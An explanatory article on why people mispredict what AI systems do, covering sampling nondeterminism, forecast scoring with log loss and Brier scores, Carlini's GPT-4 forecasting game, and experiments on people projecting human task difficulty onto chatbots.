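# Why People Mispredict What AI Systems Do

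## What is being predicted, and how a wrong prediction is scored

People who use, build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems act on predictions of what those systems will do. A lawyer who gives a chatbot a contract to summarize expects a summary of a certain quality, and a company that releases a model expects it to behave with the public roughly as it did with testers. Predictions like these often turn out wrong, either because a system fails at a task that looked easy for it or because it manages one that people had confidently called impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the capabilities of current systems as "jagged", because the same system can do very well on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. The report also warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky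 a system will be afterwards.

People can easily claim after the fact that they saw something coming, so the useful evidence comes mostly from forecasts they wrote down, usually as probabilities, before they saw the outcome.

### How a language model comes to behave as it does

Most of these systems are language models, programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers set up a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A training algorithm then adjusts those strengths to reduce the network's mistakes, so the developers do not write the rules that produce its answers. In the first stage, called pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, much of it from the internet. During this stage, a language model mostly learns to predict the next token. The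 result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond helpfully or politely.

Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Much of it is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical product. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check as correct, and penalizes the others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They choose the examples and rewards, then test the model to find out how it behaves.

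At each step, the finished model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, is the usual reason the same question gets different replies. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

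In practice, a model set to temperature 0 often gives different outputs for the same prompt. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that a large Qwen3 model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement of where Feynman was born, which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds up rounded numbers. This produces tiny differences that occasionally change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied. With arithmetic routines that batch size does not affect, all 1,000 texts were identical. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which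 an ordinary user cannot control, so for that user the variation is effectively random.

Rounding differences can change the substance of an answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to different steps and change the model's accuracy.

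### Four prediction targets

How predictable a model like this is depends on the prediction target, which is what the forecast is about. In the Feynman experiment, the most common text appeared 78 times in 1,000, so a forecast of one complete text could have been right at most 78 times. A forecast of the words "Queens, New York" would have been right 992 times, and a forecast only that the model would put the birth in New York would have been right every time.

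Those are all forecasts of a single output: what the model will write in reply to a particular prompt on a particular occasion.

Success on a task is a less specific target, because many different texts can count as success. For example, a forecaster might predict whether a model will solve a given problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. To predict that result, a forecaster had to foresee only whether the proofs would be correct, not what they would contain.

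A forecast can also concern a general tendency, meaning how a model acts across many situations, including ones nobody has tried yet. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faces this problem whenever it trains one. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that training even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects. In their example, if developers taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where that does not serve the person, the model might learn more generally to put covering itself ahead of the needs of the people it talks to. They present this as their current understanding and give a hypothetical case but no measurements. Scoring a forecast about a tendency takes more preparation than scoring one about a single output, because someone has to decide which situations count and then measure how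 often the behavior appears.

The last kind of prediction is whether an AI system will show a particular capability by a particular date. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 47 people together gave an 8% chance of yes to the question *Will GPT-4 exhibit a capability jump for Leetcode questions before 2024?* (2023). Leetcode is a collection of programming puzzles. The answer was no. Forecasting a question like this requires predicting what developers and testers will do, as well as how the system will behave.

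People arguing about AI easily shift from one question to another. A screenshot of one absurd answer shows what a model did once, but it is weak evidence of how often the model fails at that task, and even weaker evidence of what next year's models will do.

### Probabilities, calibration and log loss

A forecast can be scored only if some outcome could show it to be wrong. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) complains that people with confident opinions about AI tend to choose claims that can't be refuted. They will say that AI can never reason, which no event could clearly contradict, but avoid testable claims, such as that no AI system will ever beat a human at Go. Carlini also wants forecasters to give a probability, so that those who turn out wrong can see whether they were sure or guessing.

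A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. In an example from *Proper Scoring Rules*, a page of notes, it snows on 90% of the days with a 90% forecast. Calibration has limited value on its own. If a model succeeds at half the tasks in a set, a forecaster who gives every task a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one task from another.

Log loss penalizes both miscalibration and lack of discrimination. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to what happened:

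loss = −ln(*p*)

Someone who gives a model an 80% chance of solving a problem scores 0.22 if it succeeds and 1.61 if it fails, because they gave failure only a 20% chance. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The 8% forecast on Metaculus scored 0.08 because the jump did not happen, and would have scored 2.53 if it had. A common alternative is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

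| Probability given to what happened | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

The two columns diverge at the bottom. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit and is infinite if a forecaster gives a probability of zero to something that then happens. Both are widely used. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) lists Metaculus as using the logarithmic score and Good Judgment Open as using the Brier score. Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better, which is worth checking before comparing figures from different studies.

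Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and only by doing so. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such rules strictly proper. If a forecaster thinks a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem, reporting 70% gives an expected log loss of 0.61. Reporting a noncommittal 50% raises it to 0.69, and reporting an overconfident 99% raises it to 1.39.

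If the model succeeds on 70% of attempts because of sampling, then 0.61 is also the best score anyone can expect on that question. This is the irreducible error, the error that even the best possible predictor would have with the given information. For a yes-or-no question it is at most 0.69, its value when both answers are equally likely.

A score also needs a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster ought to beat. The easiest to beat is always saying 50%, which requires no knowledge and scores 0.69 regardless of what happens. Often a stricter rule is available. If a model succeeds at 80% of the tasks in a set, always saying 80% scores 0.50. A person who scores 0.55 on that set has done better than the 50% rule but worse than the 80% rule, which can be applied without reading the tasks.

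### Carlini's forecasting game

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players predict whether OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeds at each of 28 tasks. The player sees a question, such as "What is the capital of France?", along with its correct answer, and enters the probability that GPT-4 answers it correctly. The game went online in August 2023 and concerns GPT-4 as it stood at its launch earlier that year. Carlini warned that newer models probably behave very differently.

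Carlini's results page lists the average log loss of the other players on each of 28 questions. The mean of these averages is 1.40, the score a forecaster would get by always giving the true outcome about 25%. Only two questions average below 0.69, the score for a 50% forecast: the capital of France (labelled "Capital of Paris" in the table), at 0.118, and an integration by parts, at 0.558. On the other 26, a player who left the control at its default of 50% did better than the average of those who moved it. Four questions average above 2, including the one about the best move in tic-tac-toe (2.22). Players' forecasts were better for the best move in chess, a much harder game (1.39). A results page from another run of the game, with slightly different averages, also gives a mean of 1.40.

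Randomness in GPT-4's answers cannot account for the players' high average loss. A player who knew nothing about the model could have avoided about half of it by answering 50% to every question, which gives a loss of 0.69.

A few confident errors can raise a mean log loss a lot, so the game's mean of 1.40 shouldn't be read as a typical player's score. If four players in five give 99.9% to what happened and the fifth gives it 0.1%, their average is 1.38, even though most of them predicted almost perfectly. Even the 0.118 for the capital of France could come from about one player in sixty being almost certain of the wrong outcome, perhaps as a joke or a slip.

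The player on the first results page was 99.9% confident on 13 questions and was right on ten of them. The three wrong answers each added 6.908 to the player's total loss, and together made up 60% of it. The player's average loss was 1.23 over all 28 questions, but 0.55 without those three. If the player had said 90% instead of 99.9% on all 13, the average would have dropped to 0.78, even with the same opinions about what GPT-4 could do.

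The other player, on Carlini's second results page, was more cautious and never gave less than about 10% to what happened. That player leaned the right way on 14 questions, against the bolder player's 15, but had a much lower loss, 0.85. Converting the losses back into probabilities and applying the Brier score puts the bolder player ahead, with 0.29 against 0.31. So the choice of scoring rule can decide who counts as the better forecaster, at least between two people this close. Neither player beat a constant forecast of 50% under either rule.

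The game's numerical result probably doesn't generalize very far. The players were whoever came across the website and felt like playing, and they had nothing at stake. Carlini chose the questions, and the site invites readers to send in more that show "surprising capabilities or weaknesses", which suggests he picked them partly because people get them wrong. People might do much better on average with everyday requests. Adding players doesn't fix this, since they all faced the same 28 questions about one model. The game does show that, on these tasks, people gave probabilities far more extreme than their knowledge justified.

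It also did not record why players made their predictions. A loss of 2.22 on a tic-tac-toe question could have several explanations, and the literature offers five broad candidates for errors of this kind. Anthropomorphic expectation means predicting an AI system as if it were a person. Distribution shift means that the conditions people are predicting for differ from those in which the system learned the behavior or people observed it. Computational irreducibility means that nobody can find a process's outcome with substantially less work than running the process. Logical uncertainty means being unsure what follows from facts one already has, because one has not done the reasoning. Scale effects are changes in behavior that come with larger models, more uses or more interacting agents.

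## Five proposed causes of error and how to tell them apart

The hypothesis that these five proposed causes explain why people mispredict AI systems could be wrong. People's errors might show none of the patterns that the causes imply, or something simpler might explain those patterns. Before testing the hypothesis, it helps to know how much of a forecaster's loss comes from error rather than from randomness in the system.

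### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

Under log loss, this separation is exact. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the expected loss of a forecast is the sum of an entropy and a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy measures how random the outcome is, and equals the irreducible error for someone who knows the true probabilities. The divergence is the extra loss from using other probabilities. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to its forecast probability, weighted by how often each outcome happens. It is zero if the forecast matches the true probabilities and positive otherwise.

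For a yes-or-no question with true probability *q* and forecast *p*:

expected loss = −*q* ln(*p*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

entropy = −*q* ln(*q*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

divergence = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Suppose a model solves a problem on 70% of attempts and a forecaster says 95%. The forecaster loses 0.05 each time the model succeeds and 3.00 each time it fails, which averages about 0.93. The irreducible error accounts for 0.61 of that, and the forecaster's misestimate adds the other 0.32. A forecast of 45% is also off by 25 points, but in the other direction, and would have added only 0.13 because it never leaves the forecaster nearly certain of the wrong outcome.

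To make this split for a real forecast, someone has to run the model many times on the same problem and measure its success rate (70%, for example), because a single failure doesn't show whether the forecaster was wrong to expect success.

How much loss is unavoidable also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the 70% is an average over many problems, and the model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds apart can't expect a loss below 0.61, but one who can could get down to 0.51. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability relative to the history of a system's use, including its earlier outputs and whether they were valid. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how predictable language models' scores are, defines unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a given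 family can reach within a fixed budget of resources. By that definition, a company with a data center could avoid some loss that a person with five minutes to think could not.

### Bias, information and noise

The divergence is a single number, so it can't show what kind of mistake the forecaster made. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three components of forecasting performance. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much a forecaster's judgments vary with whatever decides the outcome. Noise is variation in the judgments that is unrelated to the outcome.

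In their example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. Someone with no bias, no noise and no information about the tosses always says 25%. If that person learns the result of the first toss, they say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, which still averages 25% but tracks the outcome. A biased forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%. A noisy forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, so they also say either 50% or 0%, but their estimates are unrelated to the outcome.

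It takes many rounds of forecasts to tell these people apart. Somebody who says 50% in one round may know that the first toss was heads, may have heard about the wrong coin, or may believe that the coin lands heads 71% of the time. The full model uses two hidden quantities, one for everything that decides whether an event happens and one for the forecaster's reading of it. Bias is the difference between their averages, information is their covariance (how much they move together), and noise is the remaining variance in the forecaster's reading.

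Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They looked mainly at forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. They estimated that the comparison groups' Brier scores would have fallen by roughly 50% without noise, by about 25% without bias, and by about another 25% with the missing information.

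The tournament also included a training course in probabilistic reasoning, designed to correct biases such as neglecting base rates. The course improved scores among people who worked alone, but nearly all of the gain came from lower noise (6.2% of the untrained group's Brier score, against 0.8% from lower bias). An intervention can therefore help for a different reason than intended, which makes it harder to identify a cause of error by trying to remove it and checking whether the error shrinks.

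The bias, information and noise model doesn't identify causes by itself, either. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked people to predict whether ChatGPT had solved various school mathematics problems. People expected more failures on the problems that humans find hard, although ChatGPT's success wasn't correlated with human difficulty. Under the model, this variation in people's predictions counts as noise because it is unrelated to the outcome, but it isn't random, and most people share it. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that their noise term might pick up systematic effects that the model leaves out.

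Averaging many people's forecasts is a rough way to check whether their errors are just noise. In a follow-up study, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. It largely cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not a mistake that everyone makes. If a crowd's average forecast about an AI system is badly wrong, individual carelessness is a poor explanation.

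### A pattern and a test for each cause

Telling the causes apart therefore takes more specific predictions, about which forecasts will be wrong and what will improve them.

| Proposed cause | Expected pattern of errors | Test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphic expectation | Errors follow human difficulty or human choices | Present the same system with fewer human cues | Errors have no relation to what people find hard or would choose |
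| Distribution shift | Forecasts are good for familiar conditions and poor for new ones | Show forecasters samples of behavior from the new conditions | Samples don't help, or forecasts are just as bad for familiar conditions |
| Computational irreducibility | Forecasts stay poor until someone runs the system | Search for a much cheaper method that predicts the outcome | Such a method exists |
| Logical uncertainty | Forecasts are poor although the forecaster has the relevant facts | Allow more reasoning, with no new data | More reasoning makes no difference |
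| Scale effects | Errors grow with the gap in size or number between what people saw and what they predict | Vary the gap and keep the task the same | Errors are equally large at every gap |

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a version of the first test. Participants chose whether to give each of 60 mathematics problems to a person or to an AI system, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. People did better than the AI on the easy half (78% against 66%) and much worse on the hard half (23% against 66%), so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. One group dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group dealt with a "black box" described without reference to humans. At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave every problem to the AI and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% of the black-box group.

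These groups had only 59 and 58 people and made up the second sample. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box description also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistration (a public plan filed before the data came in), but it did not increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" and repeated the experiment. The drop in overuse is better supported than the improvement in policy choice because it appeared in both samples. The black-box description also lowered people's expectations of the AI generally, which might have produced the drop without any change in anthropomorphism. But the difference was still about 20 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for people's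 initial expectations.

A small network that solves mazes makes a convenient test case for distribution shift. The network steers a mouse toward cheese, which during training was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout asked readers to predict what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere. To test for shift, one could show half of the readers recordings of the mouse in a dozen such mazes and ask about a dozen more. If shift explains their errors, those recordings should help a lot, and the same number of recordings from the training mazes should help much less.

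The same exercise shows what a test of logical uncertainty might look like. TurnTrout told readers the network's depth, training method and reward, along with facts about the mazes, one of which implied that they contain no loops. A reader who posted a long reply first guessed at one way the network might find its path, then realized that the absence of loops allowed a more efficient way, and changed the guess. Reasoning changed the forecast without new data, but this doesn't establish that the second guess was better. The reader had also talked to the team a little about its results. A proper test would score forecasts made before and after an hour's thought.

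Irreducibility is the hardest of the five to confirm, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. It is easier to refute, at least for a particular prediction target. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) points out that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make on each turn, but could predict that it would try to win. The paper also accepts that statistical predictions can be better than random even when exact decisions are unpredictable. So someone who attributes a bad forecast to irreducibility has to name the target, and a method that predicts that target well with little computation would prove them wrong.

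An error is a scale effect only if people are extrapolating between models of different sizes. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people a language model's answer to one question and asked how likely the same model was to get another question right. They collected 18,972 such judgments and used them to model what people would conclude about models of different sizes. Where mistakes have serious consequences, the largest models did worst, because people would become overconfident about them after a short interaction. This fits better with people reading too much into a good answer, as they might with a person, than with a scale effect, because the answer they saw and the answer they predicted came from the same model.

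### Where the causes overlap

The five causes overlap. A change of scale, for example, is one kind of distribution shift, because size and number are among the conditions under which people observe a system. It has its own row in the table because it leads to a more specific prediction, that errors grow with the difference in scale.

Using an unchanged system more often is a borderline case between scale and logical uncertainty. A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 tests, but is almost certain to appear in 100,000 uses. Anyone who knows the failure rate can calculate these odds. If the failure still surprises them, logical uncertainty describes their mistake at least as well as scale does.

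Irreducibility and logical uncertainty are more closely connected. Suppose a forecaster has a complete copy of a model, the prompt, and software that makes the output repeatable. This information determines the output, but if no shortcut exists and the forecaster lacks the computing power to run the model, they must remain uncertain about what the output will be. Being uncertain about something that your own information settles is called logical uncertainty, and irreducibility forces it on every predictor with limited computation. Logical uncertainty can also occur without irreducibility. A person may be unsure whether a 40-digit number is divisible by 3 simply because they haven't used the shortcut of adding up its digits.

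Anthropomorphic expectation may itself result from the other causes. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people who have little idea which tasks are hard for an AI rely on their knowledge of which tasks are hard for humans. If so, showing people samples of the AI's behavior should reduce the error, just as removing human cues does.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) provides some evidence that a lack of experience with AI doesn't fully explain these errors. Participants predicted which choices an AI chatbot would make for a user in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. Their predictions were closer to people's choices than to the AI's, and the researchers found no evidence that participants with more AI experience predicted better. But someone can use a chatbot every day without ever asking it to choose between lotteries, so general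 experience is a weak substitute for seeing the AI make the kinds of choices being predicted.

A hypothetical case in Vafa and colleagues' paper shows that more than one of the proposed causes can fit the same mistake. One model answers only arithmetic questions correctly. Another also answers multivariable calculus questions correctly, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the second model do well may conclude that it can handle all of mathematics. If the user then sends it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, while the weaker model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic, makes no mistakes. The user expected the second model to be like a person, who can usually do the easier subject if they can do the harder one. The user also caused a distribution shift by moving from questions they had seen the model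 answer to questions they hadn't. Seeing the model attempt a few single-variable calculus questions, or not expecting it to be like a person, could have prevented the error.

Because of this overlap, it makes little sense to attribute 40% of the error to one cause and 30% to another. Once people have seen plenty of samples, for instance, human cues may have little left to distort. Satopää and colleagues had the same problem with only three components. The improvement credited to lower bias depended on whether they calculated it before or after the change in noise, so they averaged over all six possible orders. Five causes can be removed in 120 orders, so percentages from separate studies that each removed one cause can't simply be added together.

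### Explanations outside the list

Some bad scores can be explained without any of the five causes, most simply by randomness in the system's output. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of success and then sees a failure scores 1.20, but may have made no mistake.

Forecasters may also lack facts about training that the developer hasn't disclosed. For example, if a model's training data included the questions on a test, its success on them will surprise people who didn't know that, and it may not do as well on new questions. Dreyfuss and Raux partly guarded against this by using many problems that weren't available online. Researchers could test this explanation directly by giving some forecasters the missing facts and checking whether they predict better than the rest. In the test for distribution shift, forecasters instead see samples of the model's behavior without an explanation of its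 training, although a large enough sample might make up for the missing facts.

Wishful thinking would produce errors that follow what the forecaster wants to be true. It is easy to confuse with projection. A cautious investor who expects an AI adviser to avoid risk may be assuming that it thinks as they do, or hoping that it does. A study by He and colleagues found that people's predictions of the AI's choices correlated with their own choices, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other people in place of the AI, projection was similarly strong. Participants had no obvious reason to hope that strangers shared their taste for risk, so wishful thinking probably isn't the main explanation there. It could matter much more when people have a stake in what they are forecasting, such as whether AI will take over their job.

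Forecasters sometimes don't report what they believe. In the geopolitical tournament, the best forecasters became too extreme in the last days before a question closed. Satopää and colleagues suspect, but can't be sure, that some were trying to improve their chances of finishing first. A person who believes that an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% gets a slightly better score nearly every time, at the risk of an occasional large penalty. This possibility is a reason to check what forecasters stood to gain before attributing their errors to a poor understanding of AI.

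### Hindsight bias and recorded predictions

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. It affects explanations as well as forecasts. After almost any surprising failure, someone can say that the task looked easy only by human standards, that the conditions differed from those in testing, that nobody could have known without running the model, that people hadn't thought it through, or that the model was larger than the ones they were used to. All of these can sound right, and researchers can't tell from the failure alone which one is. The table of patterns and tests is useful only if they commit to the pattern they expect before they see the errors.

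Experienced researchers are not immune to hindsight bias. Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and the selection of top forecasters had all worked largely by reducing noise. They remark that this makes sense in retrospect, then warn against hindsight bias. Earlier publications from the same project had emphasized the reduction of bias and top forecasters' skill at detecting subtle signals.

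To guard against this, members of TurnTrout's team individually recorded predictions during the project, and readers could post theirs before the results came out. TurnTrout also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. Researchers are less likely to share null results, so without that promise readers could have inferred from publication alone that the methods had worked.

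One reader gave a 92% chance that the team could edit the network's internal activity to halve how often the mouse reached the cheese, without much affecting how often it reached the top right corner. The same reader gave a 55% chance of a 99% reduction, and both forecasts could be scored. The reader declined to estimate how likely the team was to conclude that the network combined two separate strategies, and wrote "conclude what you want" instead.

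## Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Projection of human difficulty means expecting an AI system to fail the tasks that people fail. It differs from projection of preferences, which concerns what an AI will choose rather than what it can do. The accuracy of the resulting forecasts depends on how closely the AI's failures resemble human ones.

### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux describe how people judge competence with what they call the ability model, which they adapt from the theory behind standardized tests. It gives each agent, human or AI, a single level of ability, *θ*, and each task a single level of difficulty, *δ*. The chance of success, *p*(*θ*, *δ*), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that, for a stronger agent *θ*′ and a weaker agent *θ*, two ratios rise as tasks get harder:

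ratio of successes = *p*(*θ*′, *δ*) / *p*(*θ*, *δ*)

ratio of failures = (1 − *p*(*θ*′, *δ*)) / (1 − *p*(*θ*, *δ*))

The first ratio is largest on hard tasks, where the weaker agent rarely succeeds. The second is smallest on easy tasks, where the stronger agent almost never fails. (The paper prints the inequality for failures the other way round, but its predictions need this version, and the logistic curves of standard test theory satisfy it.)

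Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent solves 98% of easy tasks, 90% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones, and a weak agent solves 80%, 50% and 20%. The observer sees one result and updates using Bayes' rule.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the agent is strong | Expected success on a medium task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 70% |
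| Failure on an easy task | 9% | 54% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 63% |
| Success on an easy task | 55% | 72% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 80% |

Failure on an easy task lowers expectations the most, and success on a hard task raises them the most. Success on an easy task changes them very little.

To apply this to an AI, the observer needs to know how hard each task is for the AI. Projection fills that gap with human difficulty, partly or completely:

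perceived difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × AI difficulty

The degree of projection, *λ*, runs from 0 to 1. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that an observer combines a first guess, based on human difficulty, with a noisy impression of how hard the task is for the AI. The noisier the impression, the closer *λ* is to 1. On this account, people project most when they know least about the AI, as a careful statistician would.

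If *λ* is above 0, people should expect an AI to do worse on tasks that are hard for humans. They should also react to its results as the table shows, where "easy" and "hard" mean easy and hard for people.

### Forecasts of ChatGPT's school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this on 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test, at levels from fourth grade to high school. They gave the problems to adults online and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong, which ranged from 0% to 92%. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. ChatGPT got roughly one in five problems wrong, whether people found them easy or hard.

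In the forecasting experiment, 222 participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved each of ten problems, and 911 others estimated the same for ChatGPT. Everyone tried each problem first and could earn small bonuses for accurate forecasts. Neither group heard about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty. For every 10-point rise in human difficulty, expected success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, but forecasting 82% for every problem would have been about right.

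The slope for ChatGPT is half as steep as the slope for people, which looks like partial projection but may instead reflect a belief that machines are good at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux looked separately at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Those participants' forecasts for people fell by 3.5 points per 10 points of difficulty, nearly the same as the forecasts for ChatGPT.

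Participants' average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its actual score. They were wrong about which problems it would fail, and a comparison of averages would have missed this completely. In log loss the mistake is also smaller than it sounds. If ChatGPT had an 82% chance on every problem, the irreducible error would be 0.47. A 90% forecast would add 0.03 to that, and a 65% forecast would add 0.07. False certainty would have cost far more. Of all the forecasts about ChatGPT, 43% were exactly 100%, and under log loss a single failure on one of those problems makes the average infinite. (The experiment used a different, more forgiving rule.)

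In a test of learning, about 800 participants also forecast ChatGPT's success on a hard problem, saw it succeed or fail on a different problem, and then forecast the first one again. A success raised their forecasts more the harder that second problem was for people, by about 1.6 points for each 10 points of human difficulty. A failure lowered their forecasts more the easier the problem was, but by only 0.8 points for each 10.

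Both results fit the ability model, although Dreyfuss and Raux note that similarity could also explain the first. Participants always made forecasts about a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem was also a success on a more similar one. For failures, similarity would work against the predicted pattern, because a failure on a hard problem should lower forecasts more than a failure on an easy one. The effect for failures is smaller but harder to explain without projection.

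### Deciding when to use an AI

Forecasts that are only slightly wrong can still lead to bad decisions. In the 60-round delegation task described earlier, the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. Someone who projects fully can't settle on that policy, because after seeing the AI beat people on hard problems, they conclude that it has more ability. In the ability model, an agent with more ability is at least as good at everything.

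Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection, using the AI for only one of the two kinds of problem is never an equilibrium. They use Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which a person considers only the beliefs allowed by their model, which may be wrong, and acts on the one that best fits what they have seen. More feedback of the same kind therefore doesn't correct the mistake. Never using the AI is always an equilibrium, because someone who never uses it sees nothing that could change a low opinion of it.

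This is why they took the black-box group's lower rate of all-or-nothing use as a sign of less projection. The groups' beliefs differed in a similar way. People who expected the human-like "Morgan" to do well on easy problems tended to expect it to do well on hard ones too, whereas by the end of the task the black-box group's expectations for easy and hard problems were uncorrelated.

The preregistered plan gives some reasons for caution. In *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, Raux (2024) predicted that the black-box description would reduce overuse and, to a lesser degree, increase use of the best policy. The plan called for 300 to 320 participants. Only the first sample reached that size, and it confirmed only the prediction about overuse.

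Raux also mentions participants who might "suspect the black box to be an AI", which suggests that the description didn't tell them it was one. If so, the description removed both the human cues and the influence of people's general beliefs about AI. Giving a chatbot a less human name and manner might have a much smaller effect if people still know it's an AI.

### A parenting chatbot that misunderstands the question

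The third experiment concerned similarity instead of difficulty. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org, matches each question to answers in a collection that people have checked. The advice is sound, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one the user asked. Some of these misunderstandings look much stranger to a person than others. In one example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back doesn't help, but a person might misread the question that way. An answer about brands of baby food would be equally unhelpful, but it would seem much stranger.

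Dreyfuss and Raux collected five pairs of real conversations with the chatbot Dewey. In each pair, parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one a much more reasonable mistake. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones, which were reasonable mistakes for half of the parents and strange mistakes for the other half. Belief in the chatbot's accuracy dropped 80% more after strange mistakes, and trust dropped 75% more. When offered a link to Dewey or to a list of articles, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones.

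Over the next three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3% of the two groups used Dewey. These are only about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in which link people chose.

Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so at least one group's conclusions about it were inaccurate. But the parents didn't necessarily reason badly. They knew little about Dewey, and strange mistakes might be more common among poor chatbots than good ones, which the experiment didn't test.

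### The human generalization function

The ability model is a theory about how people use one result to predict the next. Vafa and colleagues set out to measure that step without assuming a theory. Their human generalization function, *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), is the probability a person gives to model *f* answering question *x* correctly, once they have seen its answer to another question, *x*′. The person's change of mind is the difference between this probability and their initial one, *b*(*x* | *f*).

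They define it this way because people decide what to use a model for. A benchmark fixes the questions in advance, whereas in ordinary use the questions depend on what people believe the model can do. Let *t*(*x*) be 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't:

benchmark accuracy = Σ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*)

accuracy in use = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is question *x*'s share of the benchmark, and *h*(*x* | *f*) is its share of the questions that people choose to give to model *f*. If one model correctly answers every question that another does, and more, it can't do worse than the other on any benchmark, but it can do worse in use, as in the earlier example of arithmetic and calculus.

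Vafa and colleagues prove that for any such pair of models, some way of choosing questions reverses the ranking, provided that neither model is always right or always wrong. They also needed the survey described earlier, because the proof doesn't show that people choose questions that way.

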